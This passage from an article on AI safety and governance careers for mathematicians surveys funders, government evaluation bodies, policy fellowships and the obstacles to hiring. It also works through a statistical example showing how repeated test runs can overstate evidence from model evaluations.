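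ARIA funds projects, and the university or nonprofit running one can use the money to pay people, as Dovetail does with its fellows. A logician who wants this kind of work could ask the leader of a funded project whether the budget includes a postdoc, or propose a project when ARIA next opens a call. Joining an existing project is usually quicker and also provides a supervisor.

ARIA can fund unconventional ideas. One of its seed grants supports Joar Skalse's study of whether language models could write very large expert systems, which are programs that reason with explicit logical rules. If they could, people might be able to inspect the rules instead of trying to interpret billions of weights. Expert systems disappointed many people in the 1980s because the rules took so long to write by hand, so it is reasonable to test whether AI has removed that problem.

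### The American and European bodies

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that develops measurements and technical standards. Canada's AI Safety Institute uses the same initials. The American centre works on AI measurement and security, and its Applied Systems team studies AI in real use, for example in businesses and federal agencies. A research scientist there would choose questions, design evaluations and analyse the data. The work could suit a probabilist or statistician who likes messy problems.

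CAISI advertised this post under direct-hire authority, which lets a federal agency skip some of the usual steps for ranking candidates when there is a severe shortage of candidates. This is unusually official evidence of scarcity, but NIST's shortage applies to whole occupations, so it doesn't show whether CAISI in particular struggles to find mathematicians. Federal agencies also generally hire only US citizens into civil service posts, which excludes many mathematicians at American universities.

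The EU AI Office has more legal power behind it than CAISI or AISI. It is part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that develop general-purpose models. The Commission can demand information from these companies, evaluate their models and fine them. The Office's technical staff therefore need to produce findings that would withstand challenges from a company's lawyers as well as from other researchers.

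Contract staff at the Commission normally have to be citizens of an EU country and know two EU languages. An Indian mathematician with a British visa could work for AISI, but would usually be ineligible for both the EU AI Office and CAISI.

### A test result that looks conclusive

Much of the mathematics in these jobs is elementary but easy to get wrong. Suppose a company tests two models on 50 hacking tasks, running each model ten times on each task. The old model succeeds in 100 of its 500 attempts and the new one in 130. If all the attempts were independent and the models were equally good, a difference this large would occur about once in 40 comparisons. An official might conclude that the new model is clearly better at hacking and ask the company to delay its release.

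A mathematician on the official's staff would want to see the results for each task. Perhaps each model solves some tasks every time and the others never, so that the old model solved ten tasks and the new one solved the same ten and three more. The 30 extra successes would then be three extra tasks, each counted ten times. If each of those three had been equally likely to favour either model, all three would have favoured the same one a quarter of the time.

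The new model is certainly better at these 50 tasks, but the evidence that it is better at hacking in general is weak. Running the same tasks another thousand times wouldn't strengthen that evidence. The testers need more tasks, different enough that success on one doesn't simply imply success on another.

A good statistician and many experienced AI evaluators would notice this too. Mathematicians have an advantage because they are used to asking exactly what a claim is about. They may be less good at the next step, advising an official who has to decide by Friday and can't wait for new tasks. The most useful advice might be that the model has gained three abilities, that one of them would help someone attack a hospital, and that the company should fix that one before release. Giving that advice requires some knowledge of hospitals and of what the official can ask the company to do.

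### Fellowships in policy

Policy fellowships are meant to teach this second kind of knowledge. In Washington, TechCongress places people with technical backgrounds in congressional offices, and the Horizon Fellowship also places them in federal agencies and think tanks. Fellows can see how a law gets written without first getting a permanent government job.

The Longitude DC Intensive, a newer programme for technical people moving into policy, came out of the Generator Residency for generalists and was added to cleverhack's map in November 2026. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, was taking applications until 22 November for summer 2027 fellowships in London and Washington, including an applied track in London for people in policy, communications and operations. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, has a fellowship with a deadline of 15 January 2027, one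 of the few still open to applications this winter.

Żurek counted roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for AI policy work and guessed that several hundred people finish them each year. That is far fewer than finish research fellowships. Policy employers often want experience inside a government institution, and some public posts require a degree in law or policy. A mathematician may therefore need a government placement more than another qualification in AI.

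Before giving up a research job, an applicant should find out whether the fellowship guarantees a placement, who pays the salary and whether the host can employ foreigners. A think tank can often take people whom a government department can't. A mathematician who mainly wants to test models would probably do better to apply to AISI directly, since its technical posts don't require a background in policy.

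### Why the posts are hard to fill

Location is one obstacle. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* explains that work on American policy usually requires a lot of time in Washington, and work on EU policy a lot of time in Brussels. AISI wanted its August recruit in the London office at least three days a week. It has desks in six other British cities, including Edinburgh and Bristol, but not every job can be based there. A mathematician with a partner and children in Toronto might reasonably prefer a remote job at a nonprofit. It is unclear how many good candidates make that choice.

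The evidence on citizenship and clearance is firmer because employers publish their rules. An American agency that can hire only citizens will lose some excellent mathematicians, whatever it pays. But the rules don't show how many posts stay empty as a result. AISI avoids much of the problem by opening most of its technical work to foreign nationals.

AISI's hiring record makes low pay a less convincing explanation. AISI pays much less than the frontier labs and must lose some recruits as a result, but it has hired more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Early access to unreleased models and the chance to advise ministers may partly make up for the lower pay. Pay is probably a more serious problem at the Turing Institute, which offers about half as much as AISI for some research posts.

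The need to combine technical and political skill is the most plausible obstacle, but it has the weakest evidence. Żurek's best published source on what governance employers want dates from 2023. Newer, unpublished data suggest demand for people who understand both AI and policy, and for experienced political operators. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, an interviewee called Wallich similarly argues that governments need people who can work across both fields and interpret how AI systems behave. This is one person's view, and it doesn't show how many vacancies there are.

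Żurek also found that at least a few policy fellowships had plenty of applicants but accepted fewer people than they had room for. Too few applicants may have had the right mix of skills. The fellowships may also be rejecting some of the people they need, since there is no reason to think they are better than MATS at picking the right people.
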